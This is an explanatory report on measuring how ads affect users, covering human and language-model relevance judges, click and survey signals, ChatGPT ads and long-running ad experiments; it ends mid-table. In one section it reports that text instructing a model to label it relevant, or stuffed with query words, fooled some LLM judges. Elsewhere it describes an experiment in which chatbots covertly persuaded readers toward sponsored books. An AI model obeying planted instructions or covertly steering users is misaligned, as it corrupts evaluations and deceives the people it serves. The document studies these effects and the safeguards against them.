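Some disagreement comes from the order in which judges grade texts. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, note that judges may call a text very relevant until they see a better one, and then grade similar texts more harshly. If judges graded all the old pages before the new ones, this shift in grading could look like an effect of the change, which is a good reason to mix them.

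Random disagreement between judges widens the confidence interval. More grades can narrow it, but hiring more judges doesn't correct a mistake they all make, such as trusting a convincing ad for a shop that never delivers.

### Judged relevance and clicks at Yahoo

Judges and users don't seem to want quite the same things from ads. Aiello and colleagues compared judges' grades with click rates for 28,000 pairs of a query and an ad, each shown more than 5,000 times in a month. Perfect matches had the highest click rates, but otherwise the link was loose. Sixty per cent of the highly relevant ads got no clicks, and judges called 17 per cent of the ads with fairly high click rates (between 1 and 10 per cent) irrelevant.

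The researchers concluded that a search engine should model relevance separately from clicks. This seems right, but the comparison doesn't show that the judges were correct wherever the two measures differed. An ad may get no clicks because it sits low on the page or because an unpaid result already answers the query. The judges may also have misunderstood what people wanted, and 5,000 showings without a click is a reason to doubt that an ad leads to a very useful page.

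Clicks are also too scarce to replace judges. In a sample of about a billion ad showings over three months, more than 70 per cent of the pairs had appeared fewer than ten times. The researchers calculated, using deliberately cautious assumptions, that estimating a click rate to within half a percentage point takes about 74,000 showings. Less than 1 per cent of showings involved a pair that had appeared that often.

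The researchers trained a model to predict the judges' grades from text alone, using 185 features such as the number of words the query and the ad share. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random relevant ad above a random irrelevant one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the 28,000 pairs, an older set of 19 text features scored 0.566. Adding the click rate raised this only to 0.595, while the 185 text features alone reached 0.675. Trained on all 170,000 pairs, the new model scored 0.764, making it a useful but far from perfect predictor of the judges' grades.

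Yahoo tested the model's relevance score in live A/B tests, each with 5 per cent of traffic in the test group, for 7 to 11 days:

| Use of the relevance score | Queries with ads at the top | Click-through rate | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing irrelevant ads, exact keyword matches | −5.07% | +4.07% | −1.71% |
| Removing irrelevant ads, broad keyword matches | −5.21% | +2.71% | 0.00% |
| Helping the click model | +1.45% | +2.09% | +0.52% (not significant) |
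| Restoring relevant ads with little click history | +1.02% | +0.06% (not significant) | +3.70% |

The filter is the best evidence that judged relevance can identify ads that users and the publisher can do without. It removed all top ads from about one in twenty of the queries that had shown them, and the publisher lost little or no revenue. If pages with ads still carried the same number of them, these figures imply that total clicks fell by about 1 per cent for exact matches and almost 3 per cent for broad matches, so a team that judged the filter by click yield might have rejected it.

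However, ranking the ads by relevance alone did worse than the usual ranking by bid and click probability. On 2 million past pages, the researchers measured how close each ordering came to putting the clicked ads first, with 1 as a perfect score. The usual ranking scored 0.858, and relevance alone scored 0.819. Multiplying the usual ranking score by relevance gave 0.870. This test counts every click as a success, including clicks on misleading ads. None of the tests ran long enough to show whether users came back more often or became more willing to click.

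### What relevance grades catch and miss

Relevance grades don't change when only the price of a click changes. If a higher reserve price makes clicks more expensive but leaves the same ad on the page, a judge will give that ad the same grade. A publisher therefore can't improve its relevance score by charging more, but it also can't use the score to detect that advertisers are paying more for the same clicks.

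Judges can also penalize clickbait. A judge who discovers that an ad makes a false promise, as ad C did in the earlier example, should give it the lowest grade however many people click on it. But a judge who reads only the ad, as Yahoo's judges did, may well believe the promise. The rule against vendors that "cannot possibly offer what they claim" catches only obviously impossible claims. A fraudulent shop can copy an honest shop's ad word for word, and even its landing page may look fine.

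Judges also have to guess what the user wanted. *Multi-stage Large Language Model Pipelines Can Outperform GPT-4o in Relevance Assessment* (2025) points out that this is true even of the professional assessors whose grades researchers treat as the correct answers, because they never had the need behind the query. Someone who searches for "mortgage calculator" may want to borrow money or just to do a sum. A lender's ad is useful in the first case and a nuisance in the second, but the judge can give it only one grade.

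Grading ads one at a time doesn't measure the burden of seeing many of them. If a page goes from one ad graded 3 to four ads graded 3, its average relevance stays the same, but the user has to scroll past three more ads.

An ad's position also affects how people respond to it, apart from its relevance. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 258 chatbot conversations and inserted an ad before the answer, at two points within it, or after it, without changing the ad's message or the rest of the answer. They asked people to compare the versions and converted the choices into scores that add up to 1, so each position would score 0.25 if people had no preference. Ads before the answer scored 0.18 when labeled as sponsored and 0.13 when unlabeled. A judge asked only whether the ad matched the question would have had no reason to grade the versions differently.

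Finally, a judge normally buys nothing. Even a careful check of the landing page won't reveal late delivery or a refusal to refund.

### Language models take over the grading

Human grading is slow and expensive. Walmart's team of three annotators produces about 3,000 grades a day at 50 cents each, according to Rokon and colleagues. Collecting 10,000 grades for an experiment therefore costs $5,000 and takes several days.

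Microsoft has used language models alongside expert human labellers for most of Bing's offline quality measures since late 2022, according to *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024). Walmart's language-model system has produced more than 150 million relevance grades since 2024, which would have cost $75 million from human graders. The typical wait for a grade fell from five days to between one and three hours. At Pinterest, language models cut the cost of a grade from 10 cents to 0.002 cents.

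Walmart's results show how much training on human grades can help. Rokon and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude 3, without this training, matched the human grade for 68 and 70 per cent of ads. Much smaller models trained on 1.2 million graded pairs matched it for between 87 and 89 per cent. The final system tries a small, cheap model first and passes an ad to larger ones only if the small model's confidence is low. It matches the human grade 89.1 per cent of the time, about as often as two human judges agree with each other. GPT-4 and Claude 3 are now several generations old, so a current model might do considerably better without this training.

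The remaining mistakes fall mostly in the middle of the scale. *Scaling Dense Retrieval with LLM-Annotated Training Data* (2026) reports that Walmart's system makes its largest errors on grades 1 to 3. In *UMBRELA* (2024), GPT-4o showed a similar weakness when grading text passages. It correctly identified about 75 per cent of the irrelevant passages but only about 30 per cent of the "highly relevant" ones. A model therefore has a harder time detecting a change that replaces good ads with slightly less good ones than a change that lets in irrelevant ones.

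Pinterest's model gives the same grade as a person 82.9 per cent of the time and is within one grade 94.2 per cent of the time. Its weighted kappa is only 0.51, which suggests that much of the raw agreement comes from some grades being very common.

### Using model grades to decide on a launch

Amazon has tried using model grades to choose between two changes before testing either of them on customers. Its shopping app in India had trouble with searches that mix Hindi and English, so engineers wrote two sets of instructions for a language model that rewrites queries. They had no team of trained judges and only a few days before a big sale. Divekar and Majumder (2026), in *PRECISE*, had people grade the results of 100 queries and a model grade those of another 8,400. They used the small set to correct the model's bias, essentially like this:

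corrected average = model's average on the large set + (people's average − model's average on the small set)

If the model's grades are too high by the same amount on both sets, the term in brackets removes the error. The gain in precision can be modest. In a test on public data with 30 human-graded queries, adding the model's grades reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 percentage points.

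Both rewriting methods clearly beat the old system on corrected relevance, and both then increased sales in a live test, by 4.07 and 1.74 per cent. Divekar and Majumder also say that their evaluation method correctly predicted which would do better, but their table doesn't really support this. It compares the two rewriting methods on the top one, two and four results, under a strict and a loose definition of relevance. Each leads in three of the six comparisons, never by more than about a percentage point. The grades were good enough to show that rewriting queries helped, but not to show which of the two similar methods was better.

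When Pinterest launched a new relevance model, human judges rated the new results 2.18 per cent higher for relevance, and more searches ended in a significant action by the user, according to *Improving Pinterest Search Relevance Using Large Language Models* (2024). The launch did not involve ads, which users may react to differently.

### Biases in model judges

A biased judge can still compare two versions fairly if the bias affects both equally. When Pinterest checked its model against people on US searches, the model's page scores were 0.021 too high on average, on a scale that goes up to 1, but the average error in the difference between the two versions of a page was 0.000. On individual queries, 80 per cent of the errors in the difference lay within about 0.013 of zero in the United States, while the range was roughly four or five times as wide in France, Germany and Brazil.

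The bias stops cancelling out when the new version shows different kinds of ads. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Microsoft that changed only the advertiser's name in 2,000 ads for retail products. GPT-4o rated the ads "bad" less often under the name of one large, well-known retailer than under any of five others, by 0.5 to 2 percentage points. The researchers shifted the published figures to protect confidential data, so only the differences between them are meaningful. An auction change that favours this retailer would look slightly better for users than it is. The effect would usually be small. If a tenth of the ads moved to this retailer, the bias would lower the "bad" rate by at most 0.2 points.

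Hiding company names is a partial remedy. Hiding them didn't change the accuracy of a smaller model that Microsoft had trained for the task, except when the query mentioned a company. Accuracy then fell, because the name was part of what the user asked for.

Other wording had much larger effects. The smaller model rated the same pairs of queries and ads 17 points more relevant in Finnish than in Chinese, while GPT-4o tended to favour the Chinese versions. The smaller model also put the probability that an ad for engineering jobs was relevant about 0.6 higher for the query "jobs for males" than for "jobs for females". For nursing jobs, the gap was about as large in the other direction. The researchers invented these queries because people rarely mention gender when they search, so the gaps are weak evidence about the average grade on real traffic. But a company that uses the same model to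 choose its ads could show women fewer ads for engineering jobs, and the model would grade this as an improvement.

Leniency is a more general problem. GPT-4o rated ads "bad" about 13 percentage points less often than Microsoft's human judges did, in a single run on queries that didn't name a company. Alaofi and colleagues found the same tendency in several models that graded passages of text. Human judges considered 33 per cent of the passages relevant. With simple instructions, GPT-4 rated 53 per cent relevant and Claude 3 Opus 61 per cent, though GPT-4o was close to the human figure at 32 per cent. If a new version of the auction lets in more poor ads, a lenient judge will miss some of them.

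More recent models also have trouble comparing pages. Ai and colleagues asked eight leading models to choose between versions of a chatbot answer with the ad in different places. Even the most consistent model contradicted itself about a quarter of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions. The models matched people's choices in 44 to 50 per cent of cases. Guessing among the three options (one version, the other, or a tie) would match about a third. People disagree with each other too, so a perfect score isn't possible, but a small model trained on human choices did better than all eight.

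Models do better when the task is to rate how well an ad fits. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), GPT-5's ratings were closer to the group average than those of 29 of 36 people, making it worth about two human raters. Adding people improved the result a lot, but adding models helped only a little, possibly because different models make similar mistakes.

### Ads written to please the judge

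A human judge who sees an ad repeating "best cheap flights" three times will probably trust it less, but a language model can rate it as more relevant. When Alaofi and colleagues inserted the words of a query into random and irrelevant passages, many models became much more likely to label the passages relevant. Passages that contained an instruction to label them as relevant also misled some models.

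Advertisers have more opportunity to exploit this than most writers, because they choose the keywords for their ads and so know roughly what people will search for. If the search engine uses the judge's grades only to evaluate changes, an advertiser gains nothing by inflating them. Once the search engine also uses the grades to filter or rank ads, wording that fools the judge wins more auctions. Software that writes many versions of an ad and keeps those that appear most often would find such wording by trial and error, even if nobody intended it.

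Ads that exploit the judge would then raise the relevance score without being any more useful. One safeguard is to have people grade a fresh sample and see whether the gap between their grades and the model's is growing. Bing's staff regularly compare their language model's labels with those of trained assessors, according to *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025). Pinterest still used human grades for experiments that changed the relevance model in its ranking system, even though the average error of its language-model judge was very small, according to *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest*, by Wang, Whitworth and colleagues (2025).

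## Clicks, complaints and surveys as signs of user satisfaction

Human and language-model judges have to guess what a user wanted. Users themselves leave evidence when they click an ad, come straight back, hide the ad, or give up and search again. A search engine already records clicks to bill its advertisers, so much of this evidence takes little extra work to collect and covers every page. Surveys add what users say when asked.

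A team comparing two versions of an ad system can calculate these signals for each:

| Signal | Definition | Harm it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Click yield | Ad clicks ÷ pages | Falls if ads become less useful |
| Prominent ads | Ads above the results ÷ pages | Rises if pages become more crowded |
| Bounce rate | Ad clicks with a quick return ÷ ad clicks | Rises if ads mislead |
| Landing-page time | Average time between an ad click and the return | Falls if landing pages disappoint |
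| Hiding or reporting | Ads hidden or reported ÷ ads shown | Rises if ads annoy people or look fraudulent |
| Abandoned searches | Searches without a click ÷ searches | Rises if people give up |
| Survey answers | Share of respondents who are satisfied | Falls if people lose trust |

These signals are easy to calculate, but most of them can move for a harmless reason just as they would if users were harmed, or stay flat while a change harms users.

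### Click yield and the number of ads

Click yield is more informative than revenue when prices change, because users never see the prices. In the causal model that Bottou and colleagues use, clicks depend on the user's intention and the ads on the page, with no direct link to what advertisers pay. Since

revenue per page = click yield × average price per click

a team can work out how much of a gain came from prices. If a new reserve raises revenue by 8 per cent and lowers click yield by 2 per cent, the average click has become about 10 per cent more expensive.

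Click yield is easy to confuse with click-through rate, which divides clicks by ads shown instead of by pages. In the earlier example of a third ad slot, click yield rose by 11 per cent, from 90 to 100 clicks per thousand pages, but click-through rate fell from 4.5 to 3.3 per cent because the third ad attracted few clicks.

Both measures count a deceptive ad as a success. A user who believes the ad clicks on it, and the engine records the click before the user sees the landing page, which is why the misleading ad C doubled click yield in the earlier example. Such ads can earn a publisher a lot of money. Horwitz (2025), reporting for Reuters on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, found that the company had projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about $16 billion, or 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue. Meta responded to suspected rogue advertisers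 partly by charging them more. Higher prices may deter some of them, but the publisher then earns more from each one that stays, and every click on their ads still adds to click yield.

The number of prominent ads measures crowding, which an average relevance grade misses. It is also precise, because the search engine controls how many ads it shows. But the count doesn't distinguish welcome ads from unwelcome ones. Someone looking for car insurance may want four offers to compare, while someone looking up the symptoms of a stroke probably wants none.

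### A click rate that reverses

Raw click rates can point in the wrong direction, as in the Bing example where the second ad seemed to do better below a strong top ad. The page counts show how this happened:

| Second ad's predicted click rate | Clicked below a weak top ad | Clicked below a strong top ad |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.1% of 1,823 pages | 4.8% of 1,500 pages |
| High | 18.1% of 176 pages | 15.6% of 500 pages |
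| All pages | 6.2% of 2,000 pages | 7.5% of 2,000 pages |

Users clicked the second ad more often overall when the top ad was strong, but only because those pages were more likely to have a promising second ad. A quarter of them did, compared with 9 per cent of pages with a weak top ad. If both groups had had the same mix of second ads as the whole sample, users would have clicked the second ad on 7.3 per cent of pages with a weak top ad and 6.6 per cent of pages with a strong one.

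The 18.1 per cent is based on only 32 clicks, though, and none of the three differences would be statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent level, so the example doesn't measure how many clicks a strong ad takes from the one below it. Nabi, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2022) studied this question at Bing in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Interference in Sponsored Search Advertising*. They used pages with up to eight ads and found statistically significant effects of ads on each other's clicks. They considered only ads on the same page, so their results don't cover whether seeing a poor ad makes people less willing to click on ads later.

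Randomisation prevents this mistake only if the team compares all the pages in each half of the test. Suppose the new version has a higher reserve price and the team looks only at pages with at least two mainline ads. Fewer pages qualify in the new half, and those that do are probably more commercial, so their click rate can rise even if no user behaves differently. Bounce rate and landing-page time have a similar weakness, because a change to the ads also changes who clicks on them.

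### After the click

Landing-page time is the time between a user's click on an ad and their return to the publisher's page. In *You Must Have Clicked on this Ad by Mistake!*, Tolomei, Lalmas and colleagues (2018) divide clicks at Yahoo into three types. With an accidental click, the user returns immediately. With a short click, the user meant to visit the site but doesn't like what they find. With a long click, the user stays and engages with the site. For one ad they plot, accidental clicks cluster around a landing-page time of 1.8 seconds.

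Across 40 ads, landing-page visits that ended in a conversion (whatever the advertiser counts as a success, such as a sale) typically lasted 308 seconds, compared with 26 seconds for visits that didn't. These typical times were calculated from averages of logarithms. Times varied so much within each group that, if the logarithms of the times follow bell curves, a random visit with a conversion would outlast a random visit without one only about three times in four. The fitted model puts the chance of a conversion at about 0.4 per cent for a 26-second visit and 0.9 per cent for a 308-second visit. Landing-page time is therefore a poor guide to any single click, though it can help to compare averages over thousands of clicks.

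Bounce rate needs a cut-off for what counts as a quick return. A fixed cut-off, such as 5 seconds, is simple, but the right value depends on the device, the app and the connection speed. Tolomei and colleagues fit a combination of up to three statistical distributions to the times users took to return from each ad, one for each type of click, and use the fastest group to set the threshold for accidental clicks. When Yahoo trained its click model without the accidental clicks, click-through rate rose by 3.9 per cent and revenue by 0.2 per cent. Removing those clicks evidently helped the model choose ads that people click, but this doesn't show that people were happier after clicking.

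*Interpretable Predictions of Tree-based Ensembles via Actionable Feature Tweaking* (2017) describes another rule from Yahoo. It classes an ad as high quality if the average time on its landing page is above the median for a large set of ads. This cut-off has to stay fixed during a test. If a team recalculated the median after every change, about half its ads would always count as high quality, even if all of them had become worse.

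Yahoo has also used skipped ads as a negative signal, which doesn't require anyone to complain. If someone clicks a lower ad and stays for more than 10 seconds, the system in *Scalable Semantic Matching of Queries to Ads in Sponsored Search Advertising* (2016) counts that against any ads above it that were in the top three positions.

The first seconds of a visit matter most because people become less likely to leave the longer they have stayed. *Predicting Session Length in Media Streaming* (2017) cites this pattern from research on visits after a search. But no single cut-off separates good visits from bad ones. *A Term-Based Methodology for Query Reformulation Understanding* (2016) examined clicks on unpaid results, where people stayed for 35 seconds on average. People who stayed longer on a page tended to use only slightly more of its words in their next query. More borrowing would be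 expected if time on a page showed how carefully people had read it, but the results varied too much to support a conclusion.

Someone who returns quickly to the search page may have found what they needed, such as a shop's phone number, and a long visit may mean that the person is struggling to find the price. Someone who buys something and never comes back to the search page has no return time, so the team has to decide how to count these visits, which are some of the best.

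Still, counting the people who come straight back after clicking can expose some deceptive ads. Suppose ad A gets 100 clicks and 20 of those visitors come straight back, while ad C gets 200 clicks and 140 come straight back. C gets twice as many clicks as A but only 60 lasting visits, compared with A's 80. This measure detects deception only if people discover it within seconds. It misses a fraudulent shop that takes an order and never delivers, because the shop gets a long visit and a conversion.

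### Abandoned searches and hidden ads

A search counts as abandoned if the user clicks nothing, paid or unpaid. Users may give up because ads have pushed the useful results too far down the page. They may also leave satisfied after reading the answer at the top of the page, such as the time in Tokyo, so an engine that answers more questions directly will have more abandoned searches. Bad results can also lead people to click on ads instead, as they did during Bing's bug, which keeps the abandonment rate down. A reworded query a few seconds later is a better sign of failure than abandonment alone.

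Hiding or reporting an ad is closer to a direct complaint, and it can identify an offensive or fraudulent ad even if many people click on it. But most people do neither, and those who do may not be typical. They may also hide a good ad because they have already bought the product. Scam victims may not realise what has happened until weeks later, when the ad is no longer on screen.

### What people say and what they do

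Some harms to users do not show up in behavioural logs. Stellar Moments, summarising an OpenAI podcast, gives the example of an ad so relevant that the user clicks and buys, then wonders whether the app was listening through the microphone. This would look like a success on every behavioural signal. OpenAI reportedly ranks user trust first, followed by user value, advertiser value and revenue, and treats such an ad as unacceptable. The company would probably have to ask users to find out that it had lost their trust.

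Surveys need many answers to detect small changes. If 70 per cent of users say they are satisfied, measuring a difference between two versions to within one percentage point takes about 16,000 answers from each group. The results also depend on who answers, so average satisfaction may go up if the new version drives annoyed users away before the question appears.

People's behavior may also conflict with what they say they want. Feiner and Lopatto, covering the US government's antitrust trial of Meta for The Verge, describe a 2021 internal presentation in which three of users' top four complaints about Facebook concerned posts from friends. But Tom Alison, the head of Facebook, testified that people visited less when they got more of these posts. This is a problem for anyone who wants to design a product from survey answers, but it doesn't prove that people were wrong about what they wanted.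 Someone who quickly catches up with their friends may have no reason to come back that day. Meta also had an interest in this account, because the government was arguing that people come to Facebook for their friends.

An internal Meta memo reportedly described the opposite conflict, in which users distrusted the company but kept logging in. *Low-quality content never dented Meta's ad numbers, Horwitz tells BBC* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Horwitz, a reporter, cited the memo in a BBC interview that September. A trade site's account of a reporter's remarks about a memo is weak evidence for the details, but the pattern is plausible because people's friends and local groups are on Facebook, and no single user can move them all to another site. People may keep using it for years while thinking badly of it, much as advertisers may keep paying a search engine that has no good rival.

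People may eventually use a product less, but it is hard to tell why. Meta's apps had 20 million fewer daily users in the first quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter, the first such decline in the company's history, according to Social Media Today (2026). Meta attributed the decline partly to disruptions in Iran and restrictions in Russia, according to AllMind's *Facebook and Instagram losing users, with signs pointing to low-quality feeds*. The decline therefore doesn't show that distrust of the company has reduced use.

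The weight to give each kind of evidence depends largely on whether users can easily switch to another service. If they can but stay, their complaints are probably minor. Continued use is weak evidence of satisfaction when switching is hard, and the survey is then better evidence.

### What OpenAI watches in ChatGPT

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest plans. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company chooses among eligible ads with a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction", so it faces much the same measurement problem as a search engine. The ads are labelled and appear separately from the answer, and users can dismiss them.

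In March, an update to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported no effect on "consumer trust metrics", low dismissal rates and improving relevance. By the end of August, the ads were in more than 40 countries and bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) said the company's measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong". Neither statement gives figures for these measures or explains how OpenAI calculates them.

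Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, said in June that dismissals of ChatGPT ads had fallen by 50 per cent since February, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI makes its case for ChatGPT ads at Cannes Lions*, which cites Adweek. OpenAI treats the decline as a proxy for relevance, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI says ChatGPT users are dismissing ads 50% less often since February* (2026).

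The ads may well have become more relevant, partly because OpenAI uses the ads that people hide to choose later ones. But the people who most dislike ads can also drop out of the figures, because OpenAI lets them pay for a plan without ads, or stay on the free plan without ads in exchange for fewer messages a day. Suppose that a tenth of users hate ads and dismiss 10 per cent of those they see, while everyone else dismisses 1 per cent. The overall rate is 1.9 per cent. If all the users who hate ads stop seeing them, the rate drops to 1.0 per cent, almost the same fall as OpenAI reported, without any improvement in the ads.

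Habit could have a similar effect, since people who no longer notice the ads have no reason to dismiss them. A randomised comparison would help separate these explanations, as long as the team kept counting everyone it assigned to see ads, including those who later paid to avoid them.

Outside evidence from the first months is patchy. Some advertisers reported click-through rates of around 0.91 per cent, compared with an average of 6.4 per cent for Google Search, according to Search Engine Journal's *Trust in AI search could drop with ads, survey shows*. This was early feedback, not a controlled comparison. In *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*, Southern (2026) reports how often ads appeared in ChatGPT conversations among American desktop users, which is the chat equivalent of counting prominent ads.

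Clicks on these ads may also be worth less than they seem. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) describes ads that got clicks at a reasonable rate but had problems after the click. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* that the average visit from a ChatGPT ad was worth little more than a third as much to shops as one from a Google search ad. The lower value could mean that more people were disappointed, or just that they were at an earlier stage of deciding what to buy.

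Public comment is an even less reliable measure of satisfaction. Digiday reports that the research firm Pulsar's score for sentiment towards the ads rose from −17.9 per cent at launch to 49.3 per cent by mid-April. At launch, people were also arguing about OpenAI's Super Bowl commercial and its deal with the Pentagon, so the score probably reflected opinions of the company as well as of the ads.

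### Sponsored advice inside an answer

OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what could happen if a chatbot did promote products in its answers. In two experiments, 2,012 regular readers of e-books chose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Afterwards they asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column gives the share of each person's named books that were sponsored, averaged across people, with anyone who noticed no bias counted as zero.

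| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem, because people in all four chatbot groups rated their experience higher than people who used the search page. The researchers also offered everyone a dollar in place of the book, to test how much they wanted it. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Once the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups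 with a persuasive chatbot. In the search group it fell by 1.2 points, which could have been chance.

Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, they were on average as good as the others, and the persuasion may have done readers very little harm. Real sponsors might pay most to promote products that people would not otherwise choose. The readers also gave their ratings before they read the books. The experiment therefore shows that people can be content with a choice that someone else steered, but not that they would stay content with a worse product.

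More specific questions might work better than a general satisfaction score. *GEM-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for chatbot answers that contain ads, separately measures whether the answer solves the user's problem, whether the ad interrupts the reading, and whether the chatbot is too focused on selling. It also measures credibility, meaning whether the ads make people suspect a hidden motive. But an answer can score well on credibility because the reader never noticed the ad.

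## Long experiments on how users respond to ads

Relevance grades, click signals and surveys are ready within days or weeks, but they are useful only if they agree with what users do months later. To check this, a company has to keep some users on one version of its ad system for a long time and compare them with everyone else. Few companies have published such experiments. In most of them, extra ads put users off slightly, but in one search experiment, users who saw more ads used the search engine more.

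Google's experiments concern ads blindness, in which users learn to look at or click on ads less often. People who keep seeing useless ads may stop looking at any ads, even good ones. Better ads can have the opposite effect, which Google's researchers call sightedness. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found in *Focus on the Long-Term* that both effects depend on the quality of the ads people have already seen or clicked, measured by each ad's relevance and the quality of its landing page.

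### How Google isolates what users have learned

Suppose version A is the current ad system and version B shows more ads. If engineers keep one group of users on A and another on B for three months, the gap between their click rates will probably change. Some of the change will come from what users learn about the ads, and the rest from the season or other teams' updates, which can affect one version more than the other. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that this learning often has a much smaller effect than the different ads themselves, so even a slight shift in the ads' immediate effect can hide it. They found it "basically impossible" to correct for these shifts with a statistical model.

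Their solution is to compare the two groups while both see the same thing. When the three months are over, everybody gets version A. The pages no longer differ between the groups, and chance decided who was in which group, so any remaining difference in clicking must come from what people saw before:

learned effect = (click rate of former B users − click rate of A users) ÷ click rate of A users

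Engineers call this an A/A test and normally use it to look for faults in their experiment software. Google also runs one before the experiment to confirm that the groups start out alike.

The drawback is that nobody learns anything until the treatment ends. Google's researchers therefore added another group. Each day, the system picks a fresh random set of users from a large pool that almost always sees A, and shows them B for that day only. These people see B's ads but have the habits of A users. With some invented click rates, a single day might look like this:

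| Group | Usually sees | Sees today | Click rate today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A | A | 5.0% |
| Newly exposed | A | B | 4.0% |
| Long-exposed | B | B | 3.8% |

The control and newly exposed groups differ only in today's ads, so the immediate effect of B is a 20 per cent fall in the click rate. The newly exposed and long-exposed groups both see B today and differ only in their past exposure to it, so the learned effect is (3.8 − 4.0) ÷ 4.0, a further fall of 5 per cent. If people respond differently to B just before Christmas, the change affects both B groups and largely cancels out. The team can repeat the comparison every day to track how the learned effect develops.

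Google identified users by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. Someone who clears their cookies or switches devices can land in a different group and see a mixture of versions, which makes the measured effect smaller than the true one. Cookies that last for months may also belong to unusual users. Hohnhold and colleagues argue that ad quality predicts the changes they measured, and that there is no obvious reason why it would predict errors caused by using cookies.

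They followed ten changes to ad load and ranking in this way. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, which we can write as:

learned effect after t days = final effect × (1 − e^(−λt))

Here λ is the learning rate, and one value of it fitted all ten changes reasonably well. Under this formula, if half of the final effect appears within 30 days, only 28 per cent of it will have appeared by the end of a two-week test, compared with 88 per cent after three months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports a month as the typical half-life for effects on the number of daily users when social media companies change how they rank content. The paper summarises a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms.

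### Predicting the change from ad quality

Three months is too long to wait before every launch. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore built models that predict the learned effect from measures available in an ordinary short test. The simplest model of this kind is a weighted sum:

predicted learned effect = a × change in ad relevance + b × change in landing-page quality

The weights a and b come from earlier long studies. Each study provides only one data point, so the researchers were in the unusual position of working with "extremely small data at Google". With so few points, a complicated model can fit past studies very well but still predict the results of new ones badly. The usual safeguard is to fit the model on some studies and test it on the others. But several of Google's studies tried similar changes, so a model could pass the test just because the test studies closely resembled those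 used to fit it. The researchers recommend accounting for these similarities when splitting the data, and choosing models simple enough for people to interpret. Their models worked for a fairly wide range of changes to the ads, but the effects of changes to the page design were much harder to predict.

A team can combine the prediction with the result of a short test. If people search as often as before and the price per click stays the same, then

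long-run revenue = short-run revenue × (1 + predicted learned effect)

In the earlier example, a third ad slot raised revenue from $120 to $128 per thousand pages and lowered average relevance. If the weaker ads eventually made people 8 per cent less likely to click, revenue would settle at about $118, and the extra slot would lose money. It would break even if people became 6.25 per cent less likely to click.

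Google used its findings to change the auction. In 2011 it began to account for the long-term effect of showing an ad, which gave more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. It later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

*Banner Ads Considered Harmful* (Gwern, 2017) quotes the researchers' account of one of these mobile launches, which reached another tenth of traffic each week for ten weeks. Click rates rose at once because the remaining ads were better, then kept rising as people learned to trust them. The staggered launch let Google compare people who had been seeing fewer ads for longer with those who had just been switched. Google estimated that in the long run the extra clicks would more than make up for the missing ads. Gwern points out that the paper doesn't report what happened to the number of users or how much they searched.

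Google had an obvious short-term reason to keep those ads, so its decision to remove half of them is good evidence that it believed its model. It still relied on such a model in January 2018. *How should AQ think about Pricing?* (2023), an internal Google document that became an exhibit in the antitrust case, describes staff using a "macro model" of blindness to check the long-term effects of small changes. Staff had no comparable model of how advertisers react to prices. One employee commented that Google has the right number of ads when "the marginal impression is about long term revenue neutral". By this rule, Google should add ads until the next one would lose as much revenue through blindness as it earned.

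This rule protects users only if their annoyance makes them click less. It treats an ad as harmless if the ad wastes people's time without affecting their later clicks, or if it makes them dislike the search engine but they have no better alternative. PPC Land's *Google research shows ad auction model shift* describes newer Google research that takes the same idea further by making ad blindness part of the auction, so that each user's click rate changes according to the ads they have just seen.

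### Twenty-one months of audio ads on Pandora

A fall in the click rate doesn't show whether people leave altogether. Pandora, an American music-streaming service that interrupts its free listeners with ads, ran an experiment long enough to measure this. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for almost 35 million listeners between June 2014 and April 2016.

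Pandora randomly assigned listeners to nine groups, each with 1 per cent of its audience, and a control group with 10 per cent. The nine groups had three, four or six breaks an hour, with an average of one, one and a half or two ads in each. Everyone stayed in the same group for 21 months. People heard fewer ads than Pandora had scheduled, because it often had no suitable ad to play. Five of the ten groups give a good idea of the results:

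| Scheduled breaks per hour × ads per break | Ads heard per hour | Hours listened in the final month (control = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 1 | 2.74 | 101.8 |
| 6 × 1 | 3.62 | 99.9 |
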